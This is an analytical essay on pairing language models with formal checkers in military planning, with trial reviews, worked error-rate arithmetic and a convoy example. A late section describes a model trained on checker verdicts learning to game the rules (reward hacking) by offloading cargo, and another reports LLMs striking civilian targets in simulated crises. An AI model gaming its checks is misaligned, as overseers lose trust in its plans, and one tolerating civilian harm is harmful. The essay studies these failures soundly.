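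Conventional software would be most useful for planning the routes. A route-finding program can account for gradients, bridge limits and road widths if the map data include them, while a language model might propose a road that is too narrow. The account of the demonstrations doesn't say which kind of program produces the routes, or whether anything checks the assignment of jammers for clashes. The later steps also depend on the first. If the unit isn't an armoured battalion, all three options may be unsuitable however well the software plans the routes.

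Claude has since moved from demonstrations to use in war. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* reports that US Central Command used it through Palantir's Maven Smart System to generate and prioritize about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That figure measures only volume, and the article gives no error rate for the targets. It also concerns targeting, not the timing and supply of a whole operation.

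### The Dakota State study

Schroder and colleagues at Dakota State University carried out a rare outside study of the same platform. They adapted AIP to develop courses of action for a battalion, training a language model further on operational manuals and other military documents. They then evaluated it on tactical scenarios written by senior military professionals.

Schroder and colleagues report that the application produced effective plans for some scenarios but misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent outputs and was hard to integrate with other systems. Its most notable weakness was in graphics, which is a practical problem because subordinate units use a plan's sketch to see who goes where. Schroder and colleagues recommend caution in using commercial AI tools for this work.

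A checker could reject some of the inconsistent outputs, but it might receive the same misread data as the application. The study's abstract includes no error rates and no comparison with a version that had a checker. Schroder and colleagues identify further training and better handling of visual data as the next steps.

### An architecture without a trial

Park and colleagues go furthest in assigning each part of the work to a kind of software, but they haven't tested their April 2026 proposal. A language model would read the higher headquarters' order and extract the stated tasks, the purpose and the implied tasks. In their example, an order to secure an objective implies securing the route to it. Other programs would interpret images and sensor data, and a generative model would estimate the positions of unseen enemy units. A wargame simulation would then compare several friendly courses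 of action by their chance of success, expected losses and reliability, and recommend one to the commander.

The design uses less conventional software than this outline suggests. Park and colleagues would use simple rules to identify the main features of the battlefield. But they consider today's rule-based wargames too crude, and want to replace them with AI models trained on doctrine, past battles and courses of action that officers had judged best. Such a simulation might represent a battle more realistically, but it would not have fixed rules that someone could read to find the one that is wrong. The design has no separate checker for weight, fuel or timing.

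Park and colleagues state that current AI can generate all possible courses of action if the necessary data are available. They offer no experimental evidence, and the claim is doubtful because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly. The simulation would also test friendly plans mainly against the single most likely enemy course of action, whereas Vidra and colleagues found that plans lost more often when the enemy could choose from several.

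The paper identifies mission analysis as the step that needs the greatest precision, because errors there lead to flawed courses of action. But its architecture gives this step to a language model and includes no independent check on the tasks the model extracts. The paper leaves validation through simulation to future work.

### What the public evidence leaves out

Better evidence may be classified, and contractors may have checkers that they don't advertise. Official publications haven't provided such evidence so far. According to the second War on the Rocks article, the Pentagon set July 2026 as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, missed it and made no statement about their status.

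| System or trial | Conventional software described | Published measure | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT | a game that scores plans after approval | game score 3.4% below a human expert's | how many drafts break limits; results from Fort Irwin |
| DASH 2 | not disclosed | 10 plans in 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes | overall error rates; what checks the tools had |
| DASH 3 (Nellis trial) | not disclosed | 97% viable for the best tool, 48% for people | whether it used a language model; judges; number of plans |
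| Thunderforge | physics-based simulation, as a plan | 36% faster mission analysis (vendor claim) | the test report; any simulation results; whether it has a checker |
| Palantir's demonstrations | data and mapping platform | none | what computes the routes; any error rate |
| Dakota State study | Palantir's AIP platform | effective plans in some scenarios | error rates; effect of adding a checker |
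| Park and colleagues' architecture | rules for terrain; wargame simulation | none | any test of the design |

None of these trials compared the same language model with and without a checker. Goecks and Waytowich ran the most similar comparison, but they added and removed human feedback rather than a checker. The published tests of IFPV didn't isolate the effect of its checker either. The claim that a checker improves military plans therefore still rests on tests of block-stacking, holiday planning and calendar scheduling.

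The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. A headquarters could give one language model the same set of past orders twice, once alone and once with a checker that explains its decisions. Experienced officers, not knowing which plans had been made with the checker, could count how many limits the plans in each set broke and how many good plans the checker had rejected. They would have to work from the original orders and unit records, not from the checker's formal model.

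## How much checking shortens the unverified chain

Until someone runs such an experiment, arithmetic can at least show what a checker's benefit depends on. The probabilities in the worked examples below are invented, except where a source is given.

### Forty steps in a row

Suppose a language model takes 40 dependent steps to get from an order to a finished plan, such as reading the weights, listing the tasks, choosing the routes and setting the times. Nothing checks any of them. If each of *n* steps is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and one error spoils the plan, then the whole plan is right with probability

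*p*ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 40, this is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67, so a model that gets 99% of steps right still makes at least one error in about a third of its 40-step plans.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to show that a chain's chance of success drops to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At 99 per cent per step, the chance is below 90 per cent after 11 steps and falls to one half after about 69. At 99.9 per cent, a chain can be ten times as long for the same chance of success, and the 40-step plan is right 96 per cent of the time.

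The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested these assumptions by giving language models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asking them to keep a running total as words came up. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, almost always got the first step right, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained a mistake. Its accuracy fell as it went on, partly because it was reading its own earlier errors. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the history, accuracy on later turns fell.

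Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this weakness. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy, which implies about 99.99 per cent accuracy per step if all the steps were alike. But keeping a running total is much simpler than planning a movement, so neither result gives a value of *p* for military planning.

Real errors may also cluster. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks run by language models, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In one test it describes, language models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that broke down, and those runs rarely recovered.

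When errors are concentrated in a few plans, *p*ⁿ can underestimate the share of plans that are correct. Suppose nine plans in ten contained no errors, and in the tenth each step was right only 90 per cent of the time. The average step accuracy would still be 99 per cent, but about 90 per cent of the plans would be correct, rather than the 67 per cent that *p*ⁿ gives. Each incorrect plan would contain about four errors, so a checker would have more chances to find one.

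### Handing steps to a planner

A planner makes no mistakes within its formal model, so any steps it takes over drop out of the product. In exchange, the language model has to translate the task. Let the planner take over 25 of the 40 steps, and add three translation steps, one each for the starting facts, the limits and the goal. The unverified chain shrinks from 40 steps to 18. If each translation step is right with probability *r*, the plan is right with probability

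0.99¹⁵ × *r*³.

With *r* = 0.97, this is about 0.78, an improvement on 0.67. With *r* = 0.90, it is 0.63, which is worse than having no planner. The chain is shorter in both cases, but a translation step that is right 90 per cent of the time lowers this figure as much as ten ordinary steps.

The planner breaks even when the three translation steps together are exactly as reliable as the 25 steps they replace:

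*r*³ = 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78, so *r* ≈ 0.92.

More generally, if *m* translation steps replace *k* planning steps, the planner helps only if *r* is greater than *p* to the power *k*/*m*. In this example, the whole translation must be right more than 78 per cent of the time. Only about 25 per cent of GPT-4o's problem files for Planetarium were correct. GPT-5.5's accuracy is well above the threshold, though only on small puzzles with a ready-made domain file.

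As language models get better at planning, their translation must be more accurate for a planner to reduce errors. If they got 99.9 per cent of the planning steps right, each translation step would have to be right more than 99.2 per cent of the time. A planner therefore becomes less useful for avoiding errors if language models improve faster at planning than at translating.

### What a passed check is worth

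In the other design, the language model writes the whole plan and a checker accepts or rejects it. Suppose that a draft is right with probability *q*, and that the checker catches a share *d* of the wrong drafts and never rejects a right one. An accepted draft is then right with probability

*q* ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)).

If *q* = 0.67, as in the 40-step chain, and *d* = 0.7, then of 100 drafts, 67 are right and 33 are wrong. The checker stops about 23 of the wrong ones and passes 10, so 67 of the 77 accepted drafts are right, or 87 per cent. An unchecked chain would have to be as short as 14 steps to be that reliable.

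On a hard task where *q* is only 0.05, 95 of 100 drafts are wrong. The same checker accepts 28 or 29 of those along with the five right ones, so only 15 per cent of the accepted drafts are right. A staff that saw only the word "accepted" could not tell this case from the easy one, where an accepted draft is much more likely to be right.

### Why more attempts don't raise these figures

If the language model simply tries again after each rejection, every new draft has the same chance of being right, and the checker lets through the same share of the wrong ones. The mixture of right and wrong among accepted drafts stays as it was. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. If *A* is the share of accepted drafts that are right and *s* is the chance that the checker accepts any one draft, the chance of ending up with a right plan within *N* attempts is

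*A* × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

The second factor approaches 1 as attempts increase, so the result approaches *A* but never exceeds it. The table gives the resulting percentage of tasks that end in each way for the two examples.

| Task and attempts allowed | Right plan accepted | Wrong plan accepted | No plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, one attempt | 67.0 | 9.9 | 23.1 |
| Easy, ten attempts | 87.1 | 12.9 | 0.0 |
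| Hard, one attempt | 5.0 | 28.5 | 66.5 |
| Hard, ten attempts | 14.7 | 83.6 | 1.7 |

On the hard task, a staff that allows only one attempt usually gets no plan and knows it. Allowing ten attempts nearly triples the chance of a right plan, but it also turns most of those visible failures into wrong plans marked as accepted, which become the usual result.

When a headquarters has both easy and hard tasks, retrying lowers the share of accepted plans that are right. If half the tasks are easy and half are hard, 65 per cent of the plans accepted at the first attempt are right. If the loop continues until every task has an accepted plan, the share drops to 51 per cent, because the extra plans come mostly from hard tasks. A plan that needed ten attempts is almost certainly for a hard task, so it has only a 15 per cent chance of being right. The number of attempts is easy to record and worth showing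 to whoever approves the plan.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern when language models wrote programs and short test suites checked them. Problems that took more attempts tended to be harder and to produce more false passes. In many cases, even unlimited attempts by a weaker model could not match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one.

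Unlike plain retries, feedback may improve the next draft. In the best case, where every rejected draft on the hard task came back fully corrected, 71.5 per cent of the final plans would be right instead of 15. But the checker reports only the faults it can detect, and a draft with one such fault may contain others. The evidence from puzzles was also mixed, since GPT-4 often did about as well with bare retries as with detailed reasons for the rejection.

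The LLM-Modulo scores reported by Gundawar and colleagues don't show this limit. Their checkers were also the scoring code, so *d* was 1 by definition and more rounds could only help.

### The cost of false rejections

A real checker also rejects some correct drafts. VAL, for example, would reject one that leaves no gap between two crossings. If the checker accepts only 80 per cent of correct drafts in the easy example, the share of accepted drafts that are correct falls from 87 to 84 per cent. The bigger problem is that the first attempt produces no plan 36 or 37 per cent of the time, up from 23 per cent.

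Iyengar measured the effect of a checker on language-model agents that repaired faults in real software. A single attempt fixed 32.5 per cent of the faults. When another language model first had to approve the repair, the rate fell to 25.1 per cent, so the checker must have rejected nearly a quarter of the good repairs. Using no checker worked best with one attempt, a lenient checker with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

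That advice treats a wrong repair as no worse than no repair. A headquarters would usually rather have no plan than follow one that sends a convoy over a weak bridge. Stroebl and colleagues allow for this by penalizing each false pass, and find the best number of attempts is then often five or fewer, and sometimes zero.

The same idea gives a simple rule for the examples here. Let a right plan be worth 1, and let acting on a wrong one cost *C*. Acting on accepted plans pays only if *C* is less than

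*q* ÷ ((1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)).

The ratio of right to wrong plans among those accepted is about 6.8 for the easy task and 0.18 for the hard task. On the hard task, acting on accepted plans would therefore do more harm than good unless a wrong plan did less than 18% as much harm as a right plan did good. Improving that ratio requires a better checker or better drafts, because further attempts leave it unchanged.

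### When the draft and the formal model share a mistake

*d* = 0.7 could describe a sound checker whose formal model repeats 30 per cent of the draft's mistakes. For a misreading that appears in both the draft and the model, such as 35 tonnes for convoy C's vehicles, *d* is zero.

Programming is a close parallel, because language models now write both programs and the tests for them. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) collected faulty programs written by five language models, then had the models write tests to find the faults. The tests caught 25 per cent of the faults when a model wrote them from the task description alone, but 14 per cent when it wrote them after the faulty program, because many of those later tests treated the program's wrong behaviour as correct. Prompting the models to reason step by step made no difference.

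Both rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues left out the faults that were easiest to find. But *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also reports that tests from language models caught at most about 30 per cent of faults, even when the models had both a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that trigger the fault.

The table uses measured catch rates in the formula for accepted drafts. It keeps the invented *q* of 0.67 and ignores false rejections. The catch rates for tests written by language models come from Konstantinou and colleagues, and the others come from Iyengar.

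| Check | Wrong outputs caught | Accepted outputs that would be right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 67% |
| Tests a language model wrote after the faulty program | 14% | 70% |
| Tests a language model wrote from the task description | 25% | 73% |
| One language model judging answers to maths problems | 49% | 80% |
| A benchmark's standard tests, on GPT-4o's programs | 69% | 87% |

The catch rate in the last row is close to the invented value of 0.7, but it depends on which model wrote the programs. The same tests caught 98.5 per cent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. *Variation in Verification* (2025) suggests why, at least when a language model is the judge: weak models contradict themselves and make other surface errors, while strong ones make an early mistake and then stay consistent with it. A stronger drafting model therefore raises *q* and lowers *d*, though its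 accepted drafts are usually still more likely to be right. If GPT-4o were right 90 per cent of the time and Vicuna 10 per cent, about 97 per cent of GPT-4o's accepted programs would be right and 88 per cent of Vicuna's. But a catch rate measured on one model's drafts doesn't apply to its successor's.

Adding more language models as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's data, at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong maths answers. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent. On a set of science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, using nine judgements helped by up to 4.8 percentage points.

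In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. More accurate models agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Two models translating an order could likewise make the same mistake, which comparing their translations would not reveal. Suppose each translator gets 7 per cent of orders wrong, the other also gets half of those wrong, and 60 per cent of the shared failures match. The comparison would then miss an error in 0.07 × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ 2 per cent of orders, about seven times as many as if the two failed independently.

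Voting among several programs gives a similar result. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44 per cent of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, the share fell below 30 per cent. Human programmers also make the same mistakes as each other, so a second person translating an order is not fully independent either. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Nogueira and colleagues cite, teams working separately often failed on the same inputs, partly because they read an ambiguous specification the same way.

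Using a different model for the check is still better than using the same one. *The Horizon Gap* cites a study in which three different monitoring models improved detection 2.4 times as much as three copies of one model, for the same amount of computing. On medical questions about images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even in a fresh session where they weren't told its source.

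The value of a second model's check also depends on what that model has read. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that a separate testing agent helps only if it doesn't pick up the first agent's interpretation, for example by reading its code or its reasons. *claimcheck* (2026) applies this to formal rules. One language model restates the rules in plain English without seeing the original requirement, and the restatement is then compared with the requirement. For the convoy, the model restating the domain file should not see the order.

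### Where to put the check

Suppose the first five of the 40 steps extract facts from the order, such as weights and deadlines, and the other 35 use those facts to build a plan. A perfect checker at the end that relies on the extracted facts catches every error in the last 35 steps but none in the first five. The plans it accepts are right with probability 0.99⁵, or about 95 per cent, which is the most that any checker relying on those facts can achieve.

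A different check could compare the facts with unit records as soon as the model extracts them. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that this check catches 90 per cent of the cases in which a fact is wrong and that neither check rejects anything correct.

| Checks in place | Accepted plans that are right |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Facts against unit records, after step 5 | 70% |
| Plan against the extracted facts, after step 40 | 95% |
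| Both | 99.5% |

The check at the end removes more errors here because it covers seven times as many steps. After that check, almost all the remaining errors are in the facts, and the comparison with the records removes nine-tenths of those. Checking the finished plan a second time against the same facts would remove none of these errors.

An early factual error goes uncorrected because every later product is consistent with it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of how agents fail at long tasks, describes small early mistakes that remain in tables, notes and half-finished work, where later steps reuse them as if they were correct. The output can then be consistent but wrong, like the convoy's timetable and supply annex.

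Frequent checks also save work. Suppose the checker is perfect and work restarts from the last checked point after each rejection. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a 40-step plan takes an average of 40 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 60 steps of work with a single check at the end, and 44 with a check every ten steps. At 90 per cent accuracy, the averages are about 2,700 and 115. *LEAD* (2026) likewise argues that a long task must be split into parts to be carried out reliably, because accuracy falls quickly over long sequences even when each step is simple.

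More checks also produce more false rejections. If a check follows each of the 40 steps and wrongly rejects one correct step in 100, about a third of correct plans will set off at least one false alarm. Officers who see that many may start to ignore the warnings. Checks are therefore better placed where later steps depend heavily on a result and an independent source exists to test it. For the convoy, that means checking after reading the weights, after writing the domain file and after finishing the timetable.

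Developers don't always put their tests where the errors are. *The Horizon Gap* cites a review of 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications, which found that tools and workflows received over 70 per cent of the testing effort, while the language model's own planning received under 5 per cent. Tools are easier to test because they behave the same way each time.

### Which inputs have measurements behind them

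Few of these quantities have published values for military plans. The table lists the closest general measurement for each, alongside the results of the military trials described earlier.

| Quantity | Closest general measurement | Military trials |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one step (*p*) | about 99.99% for GPT-5, adding up numbers | none |
| Faithful translation | 93 to 100% of problem files for simple puzzles, with the newest models tested | none |
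| Right first drafts (*q*) | 3 to 73% on travel and calendar tasks, with 2024 models | 70% in one DASH 2 case; 97% for the best DASH 3 tool |
| Wrong drafts caught (*d*) | 14 to 69% for GPT-4o's programs, maths answers and selected program faults | none |
| Right drafts refused | nearly a quarter of software repairs, in one test | none |
| Mistakes common to draft and formal model | only indirect evidence, from programs and their tests | none |

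With a checker that caught 70 per cent of wrong drafts, about 89 per cent of accepted plans would be right if *q* were 0.70, the lower of the two Air Force figures, and 99 per cent if it were 0.97, the higher. But the 0.97 figure came from data that people had prepared, so it doesn't count mistakes in reading an order.

A headquarters could estimate *d* by planting known errors in old plans, such as a wrong bridge limit or a missing refuelling stop, and counting how many its checks catch. About 80 planted errors would be enough to estimate a catch rate near 70 per cent to within ten percentage points. The estimate would probably be too high, because altering a finished plan leaves the formal model untouched, so the test would miss mistakes shared by the plan and the model. To include those, the test would have to start with the original order, so that any misreadings came from the language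 model. It would also have to use at least one checker of the kind the headquarters meant to rely on, with a formal model built by the same process.

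## Errors that pass every check

A checker can catch every plan that breaks its rules and still accept plans that would fail in the field. Some fail because the order was badly translated or the picture of the enemy was mistaken. Others fail even when the translation is exact and the enemy behaves as expected, because a fact is wrong, a limit is missing, the goal is wrong, a judgement has no formal test, or the final order misstates the plan.

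### A wrong or outdated fact

Suppose flood damage has cut the bridge's limit from 60 tonnes to 40, but the formal model still lists 60. The draft that sends all three convoys over the bridge passes, because convoy C's 45-tonne vehicles are under 60. VAL makes the comparison correctly, but it can only use the limit in the model.

A planner is more likely to run into such an error than someone choosing at random. Imagine ten bridges that can all bear 40 tonnes, one of which the model lists at 60. A random choice of bridge for C would land on that one a tenth of the time, but a planner looking for the quickest route would choose it every time, because it is the only bridge that seems able to carry C. Listing too low a capacity does less damage. If there were only one bridge and the model listed it at 25 tonnes, all three convoys would take the detour and arrive safely, after more driving than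 necessary.

False facts can also come from the enemy. War on the Rocks warns that decoy formations and spoofed signals can mislead a headquarters without anyone touching its software. Accidents can have the same effect. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) describes an operator who loaded a training tape of a full-scale Soviet attack onto a computer in the American warning system. When the main computer developed a fault, the one with the tape took over automatically, and people briefly mistook the exercise for a real attack.

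Comparing facts with a second source helps, but unit records and maps go out of date too, and a staff can't send someone to look at every bridge. Software can identify the facts that matter most by changing each one until the plan fails. The faulty draft is valid only if the bridge can bear at least 45 tonnes, so an engineer needs to confirm that it can today. The plan that sends C by the detour needs the bridge to bear only 30 tonnes, the weight of A's and B's vehicles. It works whether the true limit is 40 or 60, and a commander might prefer it for that reason alone.

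### A limit nobody wrote down

Now suppose the bridge's limit is right, but the detour passes under a railway arch with 4 metres of clearance and C's vehicles are 4.3 metres tall. The formal model contains weights but no heights, so the checker accepts the plan even though it fails at the arch. Varying the facts in the model won't reveal the problem. Someone has to add a height for each vehicle, a clearance for each road and a rule that compares them.

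A missing case of this kind caused a false alarm in October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large missile attack. The designers had not foreseen that the rising moon would reflect the radar signals. The system contained none of the facts that, according to Smith, led an informal conference to dismiss the warning: international tension was low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

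Smith argues that every model has to leave things out, since one that included everything would be too complex to use. His example is a traffic light that detects cars by their metal and often misses bicycles. If he is right, a headquarters can keep adding to its list of rules without ever completing it.

Doctrine already makes staffs write down some limits they might otherwise take for granted. NATO's planning doctrine, *AJP-5*, tells them to decide what condition they want an opponent's most important force to be in and which conditions they must avoid. The conditions to avoid then go into the rules of engagement and other constraints. In one example, planners must not reduce an army's armour and artillery by more than 50 per cent, because the region will need that army for stability after the conflict. Without that limit, a program that ranked plans by enemy losses would rank a plan that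 destroyed 80 per cent above one that destroyed 50 per cent.

Another partial remedy is to reverse the default, so that the formal model allows a type of vehicle on a road only if engineers have cleared the road for it. If nobody had cleared the detour for C's vehicles, the checker would reject the plan and someone would have to go and look at the road. The checker would also reject more workable plans, and a staff in a hurry might clear every road for every type of vehicle, which would defeat the purpose.

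Testing a plan checker with known-bad plans, such as one that sends a tall vehicle under a low arch, can show whether it has a particular rule, but only if someone thought of the problem first. At the Nellis trial, according to War on the Rocks, experienced operators still had to catch hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some of the machine-generated options unworkable.

### A goal that misses the commander's intent

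The convoy model's goal is for all three convoys to reach the depot by minute 150. Suppose the commander wants their ammunition ready to issue by then, and unloading takes an hour. Convoy A arrives at minute 40 and its ammunition is ready at 100. B arrives at 80 and its ammunition is ready at 140. C arrives at 120, so its ammunition isn't ready until 180, half an hour too late.

The correct goal would require every convoy to arrive by minute 90. Convoy C can't do that on a 120-minute detour, so a planner that is complete in the stricter sense would have reported that no plan exists. Because the goal is wrong, the staff instead get an accepted plan and no warning.

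A checker tests whether a plan reaches the goal the checker was given, and it has no separate record of what the commander wanted. That goal may have changed as it passed down the chain of command. Smith imagines a public that wants peace, a president who takes this to mean a strong defence, and so on down to a technician who programs a response to the difference between two volts and four. He asks whose intention a "correct" program is supposed to satisfy. Similarly, a battalion's goal comes from a brigade's reading of a division's order, and the battalion's checker tests the plan only against that last version of the goal.

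A planner can help expose the difference between the written goal and the commander's intent if the staff ask it for the least attractive plan that still meets the goal. In the convoy problem, it could look for the plan with the latest arrival the goal allows, in which C leaves at minute 30 and reaches the depot at minute 150. A commander who expected to issue ammunition at minute 150 would probably object at once, without having to read any PDDL. The method works less well when the plan does not show that part of the intent is missing. For example, if the commander wanted the convoys to arrive unseen, the timetable would look fine.

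### A judgement with no agreed test

Suppose an enemy post beside a village overlooks the detour, and C can pass only if artillery destroys the post first. A checker can test whether the guns are in range, have enough shells and will finish the strike before C arrives, but not whether the strike is lawful. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and no agreed scale exists for weighing the two.

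A staff could set a limit of, say, five expected civilian deaths, and a program could apply it, but that rule isn't the legal test. The rule would allow a strike expected to kill five villagers for a trivial gain, and reject one expected to kill six but save a hundred other people. Acceptable risk raises the same problem. A program can work out that C has 30 minutes to spare on the detour, but whether that is enough depends on what happens if C is late.

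Asking a language model to make the judgement doesn't solve this. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 act as nations in 90 simulated crises. All three chose to strike civilian targets, LLaMA an average of 3.47 times per simulation and Gemini 0.90. A score for the civilian harm they tolerated rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, so a model that seems restrained early in a test may not stay that way.

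These were general-purpose models, older than today's best, and Drinkall doesn't claim that the results predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. The study counts strikes on civilian and dual-use targets, which a program can do, but it doesn't score the models against a correct answer, because strategic decisions in a conflict rarely have one.

A headquarters could divide the work in the same way. Software would reject any strike on a listed hospital or other protected site, and would show the estimated harm from each remaining strike. A named officer would then decide whether to approve it and record the reasons. This would make clear who is responsible for the judgement, though the officer may still judge badly.

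### An error in the final prose

After a checker accepts the plan, a person or program still has to turn it into an order. In the accepted plan, convoy B enters the bridge at minute 40 because convoy A leaves it then. If the operation begins at 0400, the order schedules B to cross at 0440 but leaves out the reason. If A breaks down and is still on the bridge then, B's commander can follow the order exactly and drive onto an occupied bridge. A simpler error could be giving one time in local time when the rest of the order uses Greenwich time.

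No check catches errors in the English version of a plan if that version is written after the checking ends. In the LLM+P design, for instance, a language model writes the final English version after the planner has finished.

In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) offer limited reassurance. They asked Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4 Turbo, to summarise a handbook and a mission report. It did this well and kept the essential points when asked for other lengths and formats. But they report no count of errors, and a summary can keep every essential point and still get a time wrong. When they repeated, on another day, a conversation about which documents to summarise, Copilot's suggestions changed for no apparent reason. A headquarters that reissues an order every day would not want its wording to change in this way.

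Using a fixed template for the order avoids much of the risk. The template can print each action with its time and condition, such as "B enters the bridge at 0440 or when A is clear, whichever is later." For the parts that need freer writing, a second program or person could read the finished order without seeing the plan and list every unit, route, time and condition. Software would then compare that list with the accepted plan. This would catch a wrong time zone, but would catch a missing condition only if the software compared conditions as well as times.

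### How much of doctrine's tests a machine can decide

Each of these errors affects a different part of doctrine's five tests. The table applies the tests to the convoy plan in which A and B cross in turn and C takes the detour.

| Test | How much a program can decide | What it can report | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible | most | last arrival at minute 120; no vehicle over its limit | an outdated bridge rating; the low arch |
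| Complete | part | every listed convoy has a route and a time | nobody listed the task of unloading |
| Distinguishable | part | swapping A and B changes two of the three departure times | the swapped plan rests on the same idea |
| Suitable (adequate) | little | the written goal holds by minute 150 | the ammunition isn't ready by then |
| Acceptable | little | 200 minutes on the road; 30 minutes to spare | whether the depot is worth the harm to the village |

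A program that checks suitability and acceptability is more useful for rejecting plans than for approving them. If a plan doesn't reach the written goal, or exceeds the commander's limit on losses, the staff can discard it or ask the commander for a waiver. A pass shows only that the plan avoids those particular faults. A pass on feasibility is stronger evidence, provided the facts are right, because the feasibility rules come closer to covering the whole test.

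A single verdict for the whole plan hides these differences. A staff officer who reads "accepted" may assume the plan has passed all five tests, when the software has thoroughly checked only one. Reporting each test separately, with blanks where the software has no result, would be less impressive but more accurate.

### Plans that satisfy the rules and miss their purpose

Repeatedly correcting a language model can make some of these errors more likely. Suppose its first draft sends C over the bridge, and the checker reports that 45 tonnes exceeds the limit of 40. The model could send C by the detour, or it could have C's crews unload six tonnes from each vehicle before setting off, so that each weighs 39 tonnes and can cross the bridge. The second plan satisfies the load rule, meets the deadline and requires less time on the road. But C's vehicles reach the depot without much of what they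 were supposed to bring.

The checker accepts both repairs because the goal mentions convoys but not cargo. Its feedback covered only the weight, so it gave no reason to prefer the detour. Unloading might be a good idea if C is carrying spare tents and the depot mainly needs the vehicles. The problem is that the loop made this choice without reporting it.

Training a model on a checker's verdicts can make it exploit a loophole more often. Developers have the model write many plans, run the checker on each, and adjust the model so that accepted plans become more likely. Suppose that, before training, 10 drafts in 100 are good, 2 use the unloading trick and leave the cargo behind, and the checker rejects the other 88. If training eliminates the rejected plans and keeps the ratio of good plans to tricks the same, the model will write about 83 good plans and 17 tricks in every 100. On a harder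 task, where only 1 draft in 100 is good and 2 use the trick, the share of tricks rises to about 67 in 100. In both cases, the acceptance rate rises to 100 per cent.

These numbers are invented, and the proportions could change in real training. Unloading works for any overweight vehicle on any map, whereas finding a detour takes a new search each time. The trick may therefore be easier to learn, and its share could grow. AI researchers call this kind of result reward hacking or specification gaming.

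In a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues, some valid delivery plans cost up to 100 times as much as a conventional planner's, and no rule limited the cost. This shows how badly a plan can serve its purpose while following every rule. It does not show that training leads a model to exploit loopholes, because the researchers selected finished programs instead of training a model on verdicts.

Two precautions would make such plans easier to notice. Software can list what changed between the first draft and the accepted one, so that an officer sees "cargo delivered by C: down six tonnes per vehicle" before approving the plan. Developers can also withhold the results of some checks from the model, such as a count of the cargo at the depot. If its plans pass the other checks more often but fail the withheld one, the model is probably learning to satisfy the checker in ways that undermine the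 mission.

### Whether a "verified" label makes people check less

People have the last chance to catch all these errors, so it matters whether a checker's approval makes them less careful. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

In trials of CADET, the Army's earlier timetable software, users soon stopped inspecting its plans step by step, and officers at Fort Leavenworth left most of a timetable unchanged although they had trouble understanding it. Both observations fit automation bias, but neither trial compared the same plan with and without a label, so the effect of a label can't be determined from them.

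A War on the Rocks article cites researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita), who documented how little protection a "human in the loop" provides when the software's design pushes people to defer to it. The article adds that quickly reviewing a polished recommendation is a different task from building one, and that better models may make the problem worse because coherent text can hide a weak assumption. The article offers no measurements to support the last point, but it is plausible because people tend to read a plan more closely when it is full of obvious mistakes.

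Suppose, as an invented example, that reviewers find 60 per cent of wrong plans when they know that nothing has checked them, but only 20 per cent when a plan is marked "verified". Without a checker, they would miss 40 out of 100 wrong plans. With a checker that catches 70, they would see only the remaining 30 and miss 24 of them. This is better than having no checker, but they would have missed only 12 if they had read those 30 plans as carefully as unchecked ones. The label therefore doubles the number of wrong plans that get through, all of which contain errors that the checker couldn't detect.

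A more informative label might reduce the loss. For the convoy plan, it could state that the software tested load, spacing and arrival times, that the bridge's rating is eleven months old, and that nobody has checked vehicle heights or the purpose of the mission. It would take an experiment to find out whether tired officers would read it.

Relying on people has its own risks, as Smith recognised. Designers can leave people room to intervene, which makes it harder to prove how the whole system will behave, or they can shut people out and lose the chance to correct a mistake. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had considerable room to intervene but did not act as its designers expected. People did correct the machine at Thule, but one reason they doubted it was that it had only recently gone into service. If it had been right for ten years, the people at the conference might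 have been slower to question it.

War on the Rocks argues that if AI lets headquarters shrink, the cuts should fall mainly on people who produce information and least on those with the expertise to challenge it. For plan checking, that means keeping the engineer who knows about the arch even after software takes over the load tables.

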